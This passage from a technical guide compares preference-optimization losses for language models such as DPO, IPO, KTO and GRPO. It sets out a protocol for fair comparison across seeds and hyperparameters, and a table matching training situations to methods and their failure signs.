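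Li's language-model experiments show no consistent advantage for pairwise losses. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.2 points for IPO, 0.6 for both DPO and GRPO, and 1.8 for both KTO and SimPO. These estimates are very rough because they come from only three seeds, and the 95% interval for DPO's standard deviation runs from about 0.3 to 3.8 points. None of these figures measures gradient variance directly.

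### A fair test

A developer choosing between two or three methods can get a more relevant answer from a small test than from published rankings.

1. Start every run from the same model and use the same prompts and labels. If one method uses a reward model, compare it with another that uses the same one. *DDO-RM* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison with DPO, and recommends PPO with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses as the fairer baseline.
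2. Tune the learning rate and β separately for each method, with the same number of trial runs, and extend the search if the best value is at its edge. A shared β is not a fair setting. In the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best values ranged from 0.00001 for Cal-DPO to 20 for SimPO.
3. Repeat the best setting with at least five seeds, and check that the order of the data really changes. Comparing stability takes more runs. With ten seeds per method, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other before the difference is significant.
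4. Log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately on the same held-out pairs.
5. Measure the gradient noise scale of each loss at the same partly trained checkpoint. The starting model can't distinguish DPO from IPO, because there each loss gives every pair the same weight and their gradients differ only by a constant factor.
6. Choose checkpoints on one set of prompts and report results on another. Use a length-controlled win rate and report average length beside it, or use accuracy where a program can check the answer. Count correct answers in any clear format separately from those in the required format. A 52% win rate is only two standard errors above chance with 2,500 prompts.

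Testing six values of β at each of four learning rates, then repeating the best setting with four more seeds, takes 28 runs per method. These runs take less compute on a smaller model, but Li's rankings changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the final comparison should use the intended model.

### Choosing a method

Tuned DPO is a reasonable default for ordinary preference comparisons. If online sampling is possible, it is worth trying before a new loss, because its gains have been larger and more consistent. The table covers situations that call for a different approach. Its recommendations combine the comparisons above with the earlier results for individual methods, and the evidence is strongest for online sampling.

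| Situation | Suitable method | Reason | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical | DPO with a small likelihood term, or DPO-Positive | Shared text aligns the two gradients, so plain DPO can make both responses less likely | The chosen log-probability still falls and samples get worse, or the rejected one rises too |
| Labels are noisy | DPO with label smoothing, or IPO, with repeat labels on a sample of pairs | A finite target margin stops training from treating every label as certain | Held-out loss rises while training loss falls, or repeat labels show errors that all favour one feature, such as length |
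| Each prompt has several scored responses | Pairwise loss on all pairs with clearly different scores, or GraphDPO if many scores tie | It uses most of the information in the ranking without inventing an order for ties | It does no better than DPO on the best and worst responses |
| Only good or bad labels are available | KTO, with the two classes weighted to balance | It needs no pairs | Implicit rewards fall for good and bad responses alike, which often means the learning rate is too high |
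| A reliable reward model is available | REBEL, or reward distillation if the responses are fixed | The size of the reward gap separates near-ties from clear wins | Reward rises but an independent judge sees no improvement, or a few large gaps dominate the gradient |
| Online sampling is possible | Online DPO, or GRPO if a program can check answers | Training covers the responses that the model currently writes | Most groups have equal rewards and give no gradient, or KL divergence grows while answer quality stalls |
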